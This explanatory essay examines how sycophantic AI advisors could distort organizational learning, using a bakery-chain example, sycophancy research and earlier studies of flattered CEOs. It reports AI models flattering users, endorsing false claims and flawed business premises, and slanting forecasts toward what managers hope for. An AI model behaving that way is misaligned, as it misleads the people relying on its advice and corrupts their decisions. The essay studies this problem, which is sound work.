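# How agreeable AI advisors can distort what an organization learns from outcomes, and how to detect it

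## How organizations learn from outcomes, and what an agreeable AI advisor is

Organizational learning means turning lessons from past results into routines that guide later action. For example, a hospital might change its handover procedure after a run of medication errors, or a retailer might stop discounting in January after the discounts lose money two years in a row. Researchers have studied organizational learning since the 1950s, and much of their work examines how it fails even when the people involved are competent and honest.

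Managers now also consult AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude when weighing a proposal or interpreting a result. These models tend to agree with the person consulting them, which researchers call sycophancy. Whether sycophancy damages an organization's learning over the years is an open question, and understanding why it is hard to answer requires some background on both organizational learning and sycophancy.

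### The learning loop

Imagine a chain of forty bakeries whose managers decide to open five new shops in railway stations instead of on suburban high streets. After a year, the five shops have averaged $620,000 in sales. The chain expects $550,000 from a new shop in its first year, so the managers count the station shops as a success. They decide the reason is commuters, who buy breakfast five days a week. The property team then changes its routine by adding a rule to its site checklist that new shops go in stations. The next spring, when the chain has money for six more shops, the team looks only at stations, so the previous trip round the loop has largely determined the next decision.

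The managers can see the sales in a spreadsheet, but they have to infer the cause. A rival may have closed its station kiosks that year, or every bakery in the region may have done well. If so, the chain has a misattributed success, meaning a good result credited to a decision that did not cause it, and its checklist now includes that mistake.

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, built their account of this process on three observations: organizations act mostly from routines, base those routines on interpretations of the past more than on forecasts, and judge results against targets. A routine here is any rule, procedure, strategy or shared belief that an organization uses repeatedly and that outlasts the people who follow it. The station rule is a routine, and so is an unwritten belief that "we are a commuter business". A routine keeps the lesson but not the events that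 led to it, so a property manager who joins the bakery chain in five years will find the rule on the checklist but nothing about the rival's kiosks.

A target is the level of performance an organization uses to separate success from failure. Levitt and March observed that organizations distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either, so the bakery managers could learn much the same lesson from average sales of $560,000 as from $900,000 if both were on the same side of the target. Managers also change targets. They redefine the indicator, say from sales per shop to sales per square metre, or raise or lower the required level, usually in line with some average of past results.

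Explaining the outcome is the step most open to dispute. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces. Advocates of a failed policy tend to conclude that the organization did not pursue it hard enough. People who opposed the decision provide a check on these tendencies, because they feel no need to call the result a success. Levitt and March thought that organizations often judge their results more soberly than individuals do for this reason.

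### How experience misleads

An organization gets better at whatever it practises, including its second-best methods. Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of an airframe fell with the number already built, roughly as C<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>1</sub> × n<sup>−a</sup>, where C<sub>n</sub> is the cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant. When a is 0.32, each doubling of the number built cuts the unit cost by about a fifth.

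Suppose the bakery chain's cost of fitting out a shop follows the same curve. If the first station shop cost $100,000, the sixteenth costs about $41,000. Suppose the suburban shop is the better design, with costs that start at $80,000 and fall at the same rate. The chain has never built one, so its managers compare $80,000 with about $40,000 and choose another station shop. They would have to build eight suburban shops before the ninth cost less than the next station shop would now. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. An organization stays with an inferior routine because practice has made it work well enough that a better one never gets a fair trial. The trap is more likely when the organization settles quickly on one of several alternatives, and less likely when it gets good at new routines quickly. If the better routine has enough additional potential, the organization will usually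 escape the trap.

In a competency trap, managers read their results correctly, since station shops really are cheaper for them. Superstitious learning is worse because it feels convincing even though the supposed link between action and result is wrong. Levitt and March traced much of it to periods when outcomes look good whatever the organization does. In a boom, with low targets, or when managers interpret the figures too favorably, only an exceptionally bad routine looks like a failure. The organization credits whichever routines it happened to be using and commits itself to them, so early and fairly arbitrary choices become policy. In very bad times nothing succeeds, and the organization drops one routine after another in search of something that will.

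Success during a boom can be weak evidence that a routine is sound. A success supports a routine only to the extent that sound routines are more likely to succeed than unsound ones. Suppose that in an ordinary year a well-placed bakery has a 60% chance of meeting its target and a badly placed one has a 30% chance. One success then doubles the odds that the location is good. In a boom, the chances might be 95% and 90%, so one success multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. Ten boom-year successes, even if independent, multiply them by about 1.7, which is less than one success does in an ordinary year. Managers who have just watched ten shops succeed will probably think they have learned more than this.

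March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described a bias in what organizations try. Exploitation means refining what an organization already does, while exploration means searching, experimenting and taking risks to find new things it might do. The returns from exploitation come sooner, are more certain and occur closer to the people who did the work. An organization that follows its feedback will therefore get better at exploitation faster than at exploration, and each gain in skill makes the familiar activity more rewarding. March concluded that this kind of adaptation works in the short run but can be self-destructive in the long run.

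He supported part of the argument with a simulation of fifty people in an organization with a "code", or set of official beliefs. Both the code and the people's views covered thirty facts about the world. People gradually adopted the code's beliefs, and the code was updated to match the majority view among people whose views were more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agreed, rightly or wrongly, and nothing further changed. Organizations whose members adopted the code slowly ended up with more accurate beliefs, because the code could improve only while some people still differed from it. A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a group whose members all learned at the mixed group's average speed. The model is simple, with nobody observing the world directly, and it does not measure any real firm, but it shows how early agreement can leave an organization knowing less.

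Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argued that organizations learn in ways that neglect the long run, the larger system and failures. Their example of neglecting the long run is Ford, which cut the cost of the Model T year after year and then had to shut its factory for a long time to change over to the Model A. As an organization gets better at its work, it fails less often and so has fewer failures to learn from. It also promotes people whose past decisions turned out well. As a group, those people have had better luck than they should expect in future, and they tend to credit it to ability, so the executives with the most authority are apt to underestimate risk. Growing confidence can become a trap when it outpaces competence. It also leads people to draw lessons from the results they expect before the real ones arrive, and to reinterpret disappointing results as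 better than they were.

Levinthal and March held that learning from experience improves performance on average, but they advised modest expectations of it. The three works are reviews and theory, illustrated with cases and models. They explain how learning can mislead, but not how often it does.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to favour the user's stated or implied view beyond what the evidence warrants. Suppose the bakery chain's property director asks an AI model about a seventh station site and mentions being keen on it. If the passenger counts and the rent support the site, the model should back it. If they do not, and the model backs the site because the director is keen, the reply is sycophantic, even though it could match the justified reply word for word.

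*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separated sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement using simple questions with known answers. For example, if a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a model's agreement is sycophantic if it gives 5 after the claim but 6 when asked without it. Agreement is genuine when the model repeats a user's correct claim. The researchers then examined the numerical activity inside several openly available models. The two kinds of agreement looked almost the same in the early layers and diverged in later ones. Artificially strengthening sycophantic agreement left genuine agreement largely unchanged, and the researchers could increase or decrease praise of the user ("You are brilliant") separately from both.

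Praise needs its own definition because a model can give either praise or agreement without the other. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured excess praise as the praise in a reply minus the praise that the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability would justify. Agreement matters more for the learning loop, because a property director who reads "excellent question, but the rent is too high" still learns that the rent is too high.

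Business decisions seldom have a known correct answer, which makes "warranted" hard to define. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) judges a model's change of answer by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the new answer turns out to be correct, since good evidence can sometimes support a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. By that standard, strong sales at the seventh station shop would not mean that the advice behind it was sound.

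Researchers have not settled on one definition of sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026). Almost all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they differed substantially over which behaviours qualify. They agreed most about deference to a user's positions, and much less about softened feedback or a reassuring tone. Studies also measure sycophancy differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) measures active affirmation of the user's views, whether or not it was deserved. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark that Ye and colleagues cite and the least on another, because the first tests whether a model gives way on facts and the second tests how it handles personal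 advice.

Of the 70 papers, 44 covered AI openly giving in to users on checkable claims. Only 16 covered the subtler slanting of opinions and judgments through framing, selective evidence or omitted alternatives. This imbalance matters for firms because the subtler slanting is much closer to what a property director would meet.

### How training on approval can produce it

Developers commonly refine a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted reward. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In *How RLHF Amplifies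 Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how training amplifies such a preference. In their idealized version of training, the probability of each answer is multiplied by e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistaken claim half the time and corrects it half the time, and raters prefer the endorsement in 60 comparisons out of 100. After training, the model endorses the mistake 60% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 5. The increase is small if the original model almost never endorses the mistake.

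A version of this happened at OpenAI in 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a 25 April update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

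Approval may still be only part of the cause of sycophancy. In their work on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models factual questions along with a user's false claim. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which is hard to explain if approval is the only cause. False claims from apparently expert sources shifted the answers even more. The researchers conclude that sycophancy is largely ordinary updating on new information, but with too much weight given to unsupported assertions.

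If they are right, reducing agreement has a drawback. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion far less often (27% against 98%), including when the suggestion was correct. The questions were multiple-choice, so the size of the trade-off in business advice is unknown. Still, a firm that chooses its advisor only for low agreement could end up with one that also discounts good evidence.

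### How far executives trust AI

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives said they trust AI more than their own judgment, as did 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of individual contributors, the employees who manage nobody. Because the sample included only 503 executives, chance could move their figure by about four points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between executives and individual contributors, but it could easily explain the difference between executives and managers.

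Executives were also more likely than workers to say they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it (81% versus 71%), according to *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026). Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, suspects that executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

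The survey measured executives' stated trust in AI, but it did not measure sycophancy or record whether executives follow AI advice on consequential decisions. Trusting a model over oneself is reasonable where the model's judgment is better. The problem arises when an executive has already told the model which answer they favour. A sycophantic reply then repeats their opinion, and an executive who trusts the model more than themselves will give that opinion more weight than before.

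## Where agreement can enter the learning loop

A manager can consult an AI advisor at every step of the learning loop, from choosing the question to writing down the lesson. An advisor that agrees too readily would do different damage at each step and leave different traces in the firm's records. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, mostly on artificial tasks. Claims about how an error at one step carries over to the next are largely inference.

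### Before the result

Agreement can enter when an advisor accepts the options given in a question. If the bakery chain's property director asks which of three station sites to take, an advisor may compare the three carefully without mentioning that the chain could open on a high street instead, or wait a year. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) illustrates a related slant with two conversations about intermittent fasting. A hopeful user is told that studies have found clear benefits for weight, while a sceptical user is told that studies have found no clear advantage over ordinary dieting. Both replies can be true, so neither user would discover the slant by checking the facts.

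An advisor can also accept a premise it should reject. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four AI models business scenarios with deliberate flaws. In one, a company's leaders ordered staff to move half of their bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected. GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but redefined the goals so that the plan could go ahead, and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat went along with the order. In a firm with this problem, proposals would contain few alternatives, and recommendations would reverse when a colleague with the opposite preference asked about the same site.

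The forecast is the next point where agreement can enter the loop. Suppose the director expects a seventh station shop to take $620,000 in its first year, but the evidence available to the advisor supports $540,000, just under the chain's target of $550,000. A forecast of $580,000 would be sycophantic by Cheng and Reshidi's definition, because it is closer to the director's expectation than the advisor's own estimate is. With that forecast, the site would pass the chain's test when it should fail.

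Cheng and Reshidi show why an AI company might gain from agreeable answers even if nobody rewards agreement. In their model, the company wants its AI to look as reliable in the user's field as in the fields it advertises, and checking an answer tends to expose the difference. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers toward what users already think, because those are checked less often. If users check every answer at the same rate, the company does best by exaggerating away from what users think, because bold answers look better informed. Checking only surprising answers can be sensible for managers who are blamed for a mistake only when they departed from the usual practice, and many managers are probably in that position.

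Forecasts slanted toward the asker's view would be too high when the asker was hopeful and too low when the asker was doubtful. Forecasts from an advisor that was merely optimistic would be too high in both cases.

The target is the last thing an organization settles before the result arrives. In another of Ozturk Birim and colleagues' scenarios, a company wanted a product that would address a global loneliness epidemic and defined broad market adoption as 100 users in the first month. Claude challenged that figure, but the other three models recommended a course of action without questioning it. The test shows that an advisor can accept an absurd target, but not how often current models do, because the researchers used only one scenario for each kind of flaw and tested models that have since been replaced.

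Managers can also move the target after seeing the result. If the seventh shop takes $530,000, the director might ask whether $520,000 would have been a fairer target, given the roadworks outside. Levitt and March pointed out that a target that adjusts very quickly to results stays close to current performance, so passing or failing becomes almost a matter of chance. The firm would still label its projects as successes or failures, but it would learn little from the labels. If this is happening, dated records should show managers lowering targets after results came in, mostly for projects that senior people favoured. The review might also use a different measure of success from the one in the proposal.

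### Explaining the result

Most business failures have several possible causes, so a well-informed advisor can nearly always offer an external one. The closest evidence on how this affects people comes from personal disputes. In a live experiment for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked with an AI model about a real conflict from their past. Sycophantic replies made them more certain that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. If managers respond the same way to sycophantic advice about failed projects, they will see less reason to change the routine that caused the failure.

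To see how much this could matter, suppose the bakery chain launches new products in one of two ways. Its managers prefer to put a product in all forty shops at once, which succeeds 45% of the time. Trying it in four shops first succeeds 60% of the time. At those rates, twenty launches of each kind give the managers nine successes and eleven failures from launching everywhere, and twelve successes and eight failures from starting with four shops.

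Now suppose that managers reviewing the launches excuse some of the favoured method's failures as bad luck. If they excuse five of the eleven, they count nine successes in fifteen launches, or 60%, and the two methods look equally good. If they excuse a sixth, the worse method looks better. In general, if they excuse a share d of the favoured method's failures, its perceived success rate is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55(1 − d)), which exceeds 60% when d is above about 0.45.

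| Share of failures excused (d) | Launching everywhere | Trial first, no failures excused | Trial first, same share excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| 40% | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 67% | 60% | 79% |

If the managers excuse the same share of each method's failures, they become too confident in both, but the better method still ranks higher, however large that share is. An advisor that consoled everyone alike would therefore not create this trap, because the excuses have to favour the method the user already prefers. If the managers excuse 20% of the failures of trial-first launches, the ranking reverses only when they excuse more than 56% of the failures of launching everywhere.

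Excusing failures at the same rate for every method can still do harm when the firm has used only one. Suppose the chain has never tried a product in a few shops first, and its managers would look for a new method only if their success rate fell below 55%. Leaving 40% of failures out of the count as excused raises the perceived rate from 45% to 58%, so the managers don't look for a new method.

Some failures are bad luck, and a reviewer who excuses them may be right. But luck also produces successes, and a fair review would discount those by the same standard. If roadworks excuse a failed station shop, a new office block next door should reduce the credit for a successful one. To detect uneven treatment, an organization can check whether reviewers blame outside events more often for the failures of favoured projects than for comparable failures elsewhere, and whether they rarely mention them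 when a favoured project succeeds.

### The written lesson

When a firm stores its lessons where both people and AI tools will read them, the tools may lose the reasons to doubt a lesson. Some AI products take short notes on a conversation and give them to the model in later ones. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user held a mistaken view, then tested whether five models would adopt it. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 1.6% of the time when it had the full earlier conversation, and 40.2% of the time when it had only notes from a memory product called Mem0. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the correction. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

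*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025), which used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, also found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement. In a firm, such profiles could preserve the property director's view that roadworks made a shop fail but lose the finance manager's objection that sales were falling before the roadworks began. Another of Bensal and colleagues' results suggests a possible remedy. When the simulated user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

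Written lessons can mislead even when there is no user to please. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested eleven AI models that wrote lessons from a single run of a task and then chose between two tools for the next run. The models could see a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, which made it clear which tool was more reliable. When the better tool had failed by chance, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Most of the effect came from cases where the log contained no statement that failures were independent, so a model could reasonably suspect a continuing fault. Five of the eleven models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, showed little or no effect.

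Those lessons overreacted to failure rather than excusing it. Nakayashiki found almost no comparable effect when the worse tool succeeded by luck. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that AI-written lessons turn lucky successes into rules, at least when the model can see a long and accurate record. A firm's record of station shops is much shorter than the experiment's 180 runs.

A bad lesson may return after it is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, can follow a mistaken rule, record what it did, and later infer the same rule from that record. They found links between earlier and later lessons that fit this account but do not prove it. In their tests on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, agents that kept only records of past events outperformed agents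 that kept only lessons in seven of nine comparisons. At the bakery chain, a site rule could be removed from the checklist and return after someone asks an AI tool to summarize the past five years of openings, nearly all of which were in stations.

### How the error could last for years

Practice with the worse method makes the mistake harder to correct. Suppose the chain abandons trials because of its excused failures, and gets better at launching everywhere until 55% of those launches succeed. Managers now need to excuse only 19% of failures, down from 45%, for launching everywhere to match the old 60% figure for trials. Once practice takes the true rate past 60%, they need no excuses. Trials might have reached 75% with as much practice, but nobody has run one for years. The chain is now in a competency trap, and replacing the sycophantic advisor with an honest one would not free it, because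 an honest reading of its own figures supports the worse method.

AI tools could speed up that practice. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes writing a software company's know-how as "skills", which are instructions that AI agents follow as they work. It acknowledges that a company with many skills may fall into competency traps. Where no skill exists, the agents use general reasoning, which leaves some room for new approaches, but that room shrinks as the company writes more skills.

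Staff turnover can preserve an error, since newcomers inherit the rule without its history, but it can also expose one. Levitt and March observed that new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than the leaders who produced them, and that newcomers experiment more when they have not fully absorbed the rules. An AI assistant that teaches every newcomer the station rule in their first week would reduce this experimentation. Levitt and March raised a similar concern about expert systems in 1988. They thought more reliable retrieval of routines would remove some of the accidental experiments that come from forgetting, and so would probably make learning harder.

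A single model that advises many teams could make one opinion look like several. Suppose the property team's rule goes into a shared assistant. The marketing team then asks the assistant where the brand is strongest, and it answers "stations". Marketing builds its plan around commuters, and the property team takes the plan as independent support for its rule. Levitt and March described the same problem among organizations that copy one another, where part of what each learns from the others is what it already believed.

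*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback formally. Each person starts with one imperfect estimate of the same fact. At every step, people average their own and other people's current beliefs with an AI's output, and the AI moves its output toward a weighted average of people's beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the paper examines how far that consensus lies from the simple average of the original estimates, which is the best estimate that information allows.

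If the AI updates quickly, almost no choice of weights reliably improves the consensus across different social networks and levels of AI use. The risk is greatest when one group dominates the data. If one of two groups is twice the size of the other, and both rely on the AI equally, the AI always makes the consensus worse once it gives the larger group more than 80% of the weight. These effects can occur without sycophancy. An AI that also favoured each user's opinion might slow the convergence by giving teams different answers, so the combined effect is uncertain.

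Colleagues may also argue less. The Texas McCombs interview *Smart Machines Can Make Organizations Less Smart* covers an article on AI and organizational learning that the information systems scholar Sirkka Jarvenpaa wrote with Liisa Välikangas. Jarvenpaa argues that organizations learn through discussion and through people who play devil's advocate, and that AI tools can displace both. A model's answer comes without the context of who recorded the facts and when, and it comes before anyone has had time to put a hunch into words. A colleague who looks uneasy during a presentation may know something useful that only a conversation would bring out.

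Jarvenpaa and Välikangas argue from a survey of existing research and do not measure how much discussion firms have lost. The nearest experimental evidence is about private life. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week study with 1,364 participants. People who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over AI than people who talked to a neutral one. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale and came mainly from feeling understood. A property director who feels understood by an AI advisor might consult the sceptical finance manager less often, but nobody in that study was making decisions for a firm.

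Even perfectly accurate advice could reduce what colleagues learn from one another. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. When they study their own situation, they also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. AI advice about their situation improves their decisions now, so they study less, and the shared knowledge grows more slowly while part of it goes out of date. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, the shared knowledge eventually falls to zero, and the advice becomes useless without it.

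That extreme result depends on the assumption that advice about one's own situation has no value without general knowledge, and the model describes communities, not firms. Still, a bakery manager who gets a good answer from an AI about a site may not visit it, and would then have nothing to tell the manager who chooses the next one. In this model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, so a firm has an option besides limiting AI use.

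In a related argument, Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) suggest in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that people develop varied ways of acting by dealing with their surroundings directly, so if a machine makes the decisions, that variety may shrink and the organization's learning may become more short-sighted. Their argument is theoretical, and it applies less strongly where a manager still decides after hearing the advice.

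### How an AI advisor could speed up learning

The bakery chain opens five or six shops a year, which gives it very little experience to learn from. An AI advisor can draw on what happened to other chains, and Levitt and March thought borrowing others' experience was one of the few remedies for having too little of one's own. Sometimes a single fact would be enough to change what the managers conclude. If the advisor had mentioned that a rival closed its station kiosks during the first year, the managers might never have credited their success to the location.

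Agreement need not cancel this benefit. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models an AI that has useful information but shifts its message toward each user's leaning. A user who knows the size of the shift can subtract it. If the property director knows that forecasts run $40,000 too close to the hoped-for figure, she can read a forecast of $580,000 as $540,000. Users who underestimate the shift still learn something, but they stay too close to their initial view. In practice, few managers know how large the shift is. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines what happens when people treat such replies as ordinary evidence.

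The mechanisms that spread errors can also spread corrections. In the memory experiment by Bensal and colleagues, when simulated users held correct beliefs, stored notes corrected 72–87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions and 38–43% on science and medicine. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that several specialized AIs bring the consensus closer to the truth on every topic than no AI does, when each AI learns from the people who know its subject and those people rely on it most. Replacing them with one shared AI makes the consensus worse on at least one topic. This suggests that a property assistant that learns from property managers would be safer than one assistant for the whole chain, provided the managers' own records are sound.

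AI can also do some of the exploring that firms tend to neglect. In the simulations in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues), machine learning reduced an organization's need for its people to search for new ideas. Human adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but did harm under some conditions. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) simulates a population in which some members are machines that may find strategies people overlook, and learners choose whom to copy by looking at rewards. A better strategy can spread that way as long as the rewards are visible and accurate, which they are not in a firm that excuses the failures of its favourite method.

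An organization can learn faster in some areas while persisting in an error in another, which makes an advisor's overall effect hard to judge from results. Suppose the bakery's advisor excuses half the failures of launching everywhere, so the managers keep that method, but also improves the recipes and prices enough to raise the method's success rate from 45% to 65%. The chain now does better than the 60% it would have achieved with trials and no advisor. The managers would have good reason to be pleased with the advisor, but they would not see that the same recipes and prices might have succeeded 75% of the time if tried in four shops first.

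## What flattery and past success did to firms before AI

AI advisors are too new for there to be long-term studies of the firms that use them. But executives have long had agreeable human advisors, and several studies have traced what later happened to their companies.

### Flattered chief executives

In *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern examined whether flattery makes chief executives slower to change a failing strategy. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 public US companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. They then dropped executives who left within three years and companies where too few directors had answered a separate survey, which left a final sample of 451.

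Executives may not know how much people flatter them, so the researchers also surveyed the people in a position to do it. Most were directors and senior managers at other companies, a few were subordinates, and 3,135 replied. On average, each had given the chief executive 3.6 compliments in the past year that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight on a strategic issue. Each had also voiced agreement 3.3 times with a strategic opinion they did not fully share. The executives' own counts of such remarks closely matched these reports.

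In a preliminary interview, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading a company through a rough patch. The industry was recovering at the same time, which could have been the main reason for the turnaround, but the manager "didn't mention that". A true but incomplete remark like this helps people credit a success to the wrong cause.

Park and co-authors measured overconfidence by asking each chief executive to rate their own strategic judgment and leadership against those of other chief executives, then subtracting the average rating the executive's colleagues gave them. They used company accounts to measure strategic change as two-year shifts in spending, debt and the range of markets the company served.

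Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and the more overconfident ones changed strategy less when their companies fell behind competitors. Companies that changed less performed worse two years later. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so flattery accounted for only about 6% of the variation in overconfidence.

The evidence also gets weaker further along the chain, as the t-statistics show. A t-statistic divides an estimate by a measure of its uncertainty, and values beyond about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. It was about 9 both for the link from flattery to overconfidence and for the link from overconfidence to keeping a failing strategy. It was 2.7 for the whole path from flattery to later performance and 2.2 for the path on to dismissal.

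In the study, among companies performing well below average, chief executives who received one standard deviation more flattery than average were 64% more likely to lose their jobs. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 such executives would otherwise have been dismissed, it would mean about 16 in 100.

Park and colleagues found that flattered executives received as much negative information from colleagues as other executives did. The study asked both the executives and their colleagues how often the colleagues had passed on such information about performance, the execution of the strategy, competitors or the views of outsiders. Flattered executives also received no more good news than others, and accounting for all this information did not remove the effect of flattery on their persistence.

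This finding suggests that the problem is how executives interpret bad results. Park and colleagues argue that overconfident leaders blame the industry, the economy or the managers who carried out the plan, much as the bakery managers made excuses when launching everywhere failed. The study did not record how executives explained their results, so these excuses remain theoretical. A count of bad news also doesn't show how bluntly people delivered it. Even so, a firm could not rule out harm from an AI advisor just by showing that it reports disappointing figures accurately.

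Some other trait of chief executives might explain both the flattery they receive and their stubbornness. Colleagues' ratings of a chief executive's ability were almost unrelated to how much they flattered that person (a correlation of −0.03), so weak leaders don't seem to attract more flattery. The results also held when the researchers controlled for a measure of narcissism, in case vain leaders invite flattery and are stubborn anyway, and for the executive's overconfidence a year earlier in the 313 cases where they had it. These checks make the alternatives less likely but don't rule them out. For example, a chief executive who seems certain might both discourage disagreement and stick to plans.

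### Looking for agreement, and keeping quiet

Executives can also seek agreement. McDonald and Westphal (2003), in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, surveyed the chief executives of large US companies in January 1999 and ended with a sample of 241. On average, they had asked senior managers at other companies for strategic advice about nine times in the past year, and about three-quarters of those conversations were with friends.

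When a company was doing badly, its chief executive consulted friends more and other people less, but got about the same amount of advice overall. Over the next two years, companies whose chief executives relied more on friends made smaller changes to their range of products and countries. Advice from people who were not friends was associated with larger changes. Advice from people in the same industry or with a similar professional background mostly followed the same pattern as advice from friends.

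Among companies already struggling, advice from friends and similar people was associated with worse performance after three and four years, but not after one or two. If AI advice worked the same way, a firm that judged its advisor after two years would probably find nothing wrong.

McDonald and Westphal recorded whom the executives consulted but not what those people advised. They inferred that friends mostly confirmed the executives' views, since friends tend to hold similar opinions and feel obliged to be supportive. That is plausible, but friends could also have given frank advice that the executives ignored.

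The researchers checked more carefully whether poor results changed whom executives consulted, since relying on friends could instead have led to the poor results. They controlled for each executive's earlier habits and found that consulting friends did not predict performance in the following two years. In a later survey of 123 executives, five of the six expected links between poor results and the choice of advisor appeared again.

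The effect of advice on strategy is harder to establish. An executive who has already decided to keep the current strategy may turn to friends for reassurance. The advice would then come before the inaction without causing it. The same problem will arise with AI advisors, because a manager may consult one only after making a decision.

A company's board is supposed to catch errors that its chief executive misses. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors (board members who don't work for the company) at medium-sized US firms. When performance was poor, directors tended to underestimate how many of their fellow directors shared their doubts about the strategy, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. They were therefore less likely to voice those doubts, and the board was less likely to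 change strategy.

A Stanford Social Innovation Review article on the research gives the example of a Denver charity that wanted to provide clean needles to drug users. After the city council refused to legalize this, one forceful board member proposed doing it anyway. Mary Seawell, the vice president, sat through months of planning meetings believing that only she had misgivings. When she finally objected, several others quickly agreed.

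Directors were more likely to stay silent on boards whose members had different backgrounds and few friendships with one another. This surprised Benoît Monin, a Stanford psychologist who commented on the study, because researchers usually blame silence on groups that are too close. McDonald and Westphal's work suggests that friends outside the company reinforce a chief executive's view, but friendships among directors seem to make it easier to admit a doubt. The effect of trust may depend on whether the people who trust each other already agree.

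*Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* extends the argument to stock analysts, who may underestimate how many of their peers have reservations about share buybacks. It does not replicate the study of boards.

### Persistence after success

Leaders can become attached to a strategy without anyone flattering them. The US government opened the airline industry to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980, which suddenly made strategies that had worked under regulation less suitable. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) compared the five years before deregulation with the five years after it for 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies.

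The study tracked seven strategic measures in each industry, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking company's average length of haul. It counted a company as persistent if these measures varied little after deregulation. In both industries, companies that had been more profitable than their rivals before deregulation were more persistent afterwards. The relationship was strong for airlines (a standardized coefficient of 0.83) and much weaker for trucking companies (0.24).

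The more persistent companies also suffered larger falls in profitability, although the result for trucking was only borderline significant. Persistence may not explain all of the difference, because the most successful companies were also the most persistent, and a company that has had unusually good years tends to fall back toward the average whatever it does. Audia and colleagues did not control for past success when they estimated the harm from persistence.

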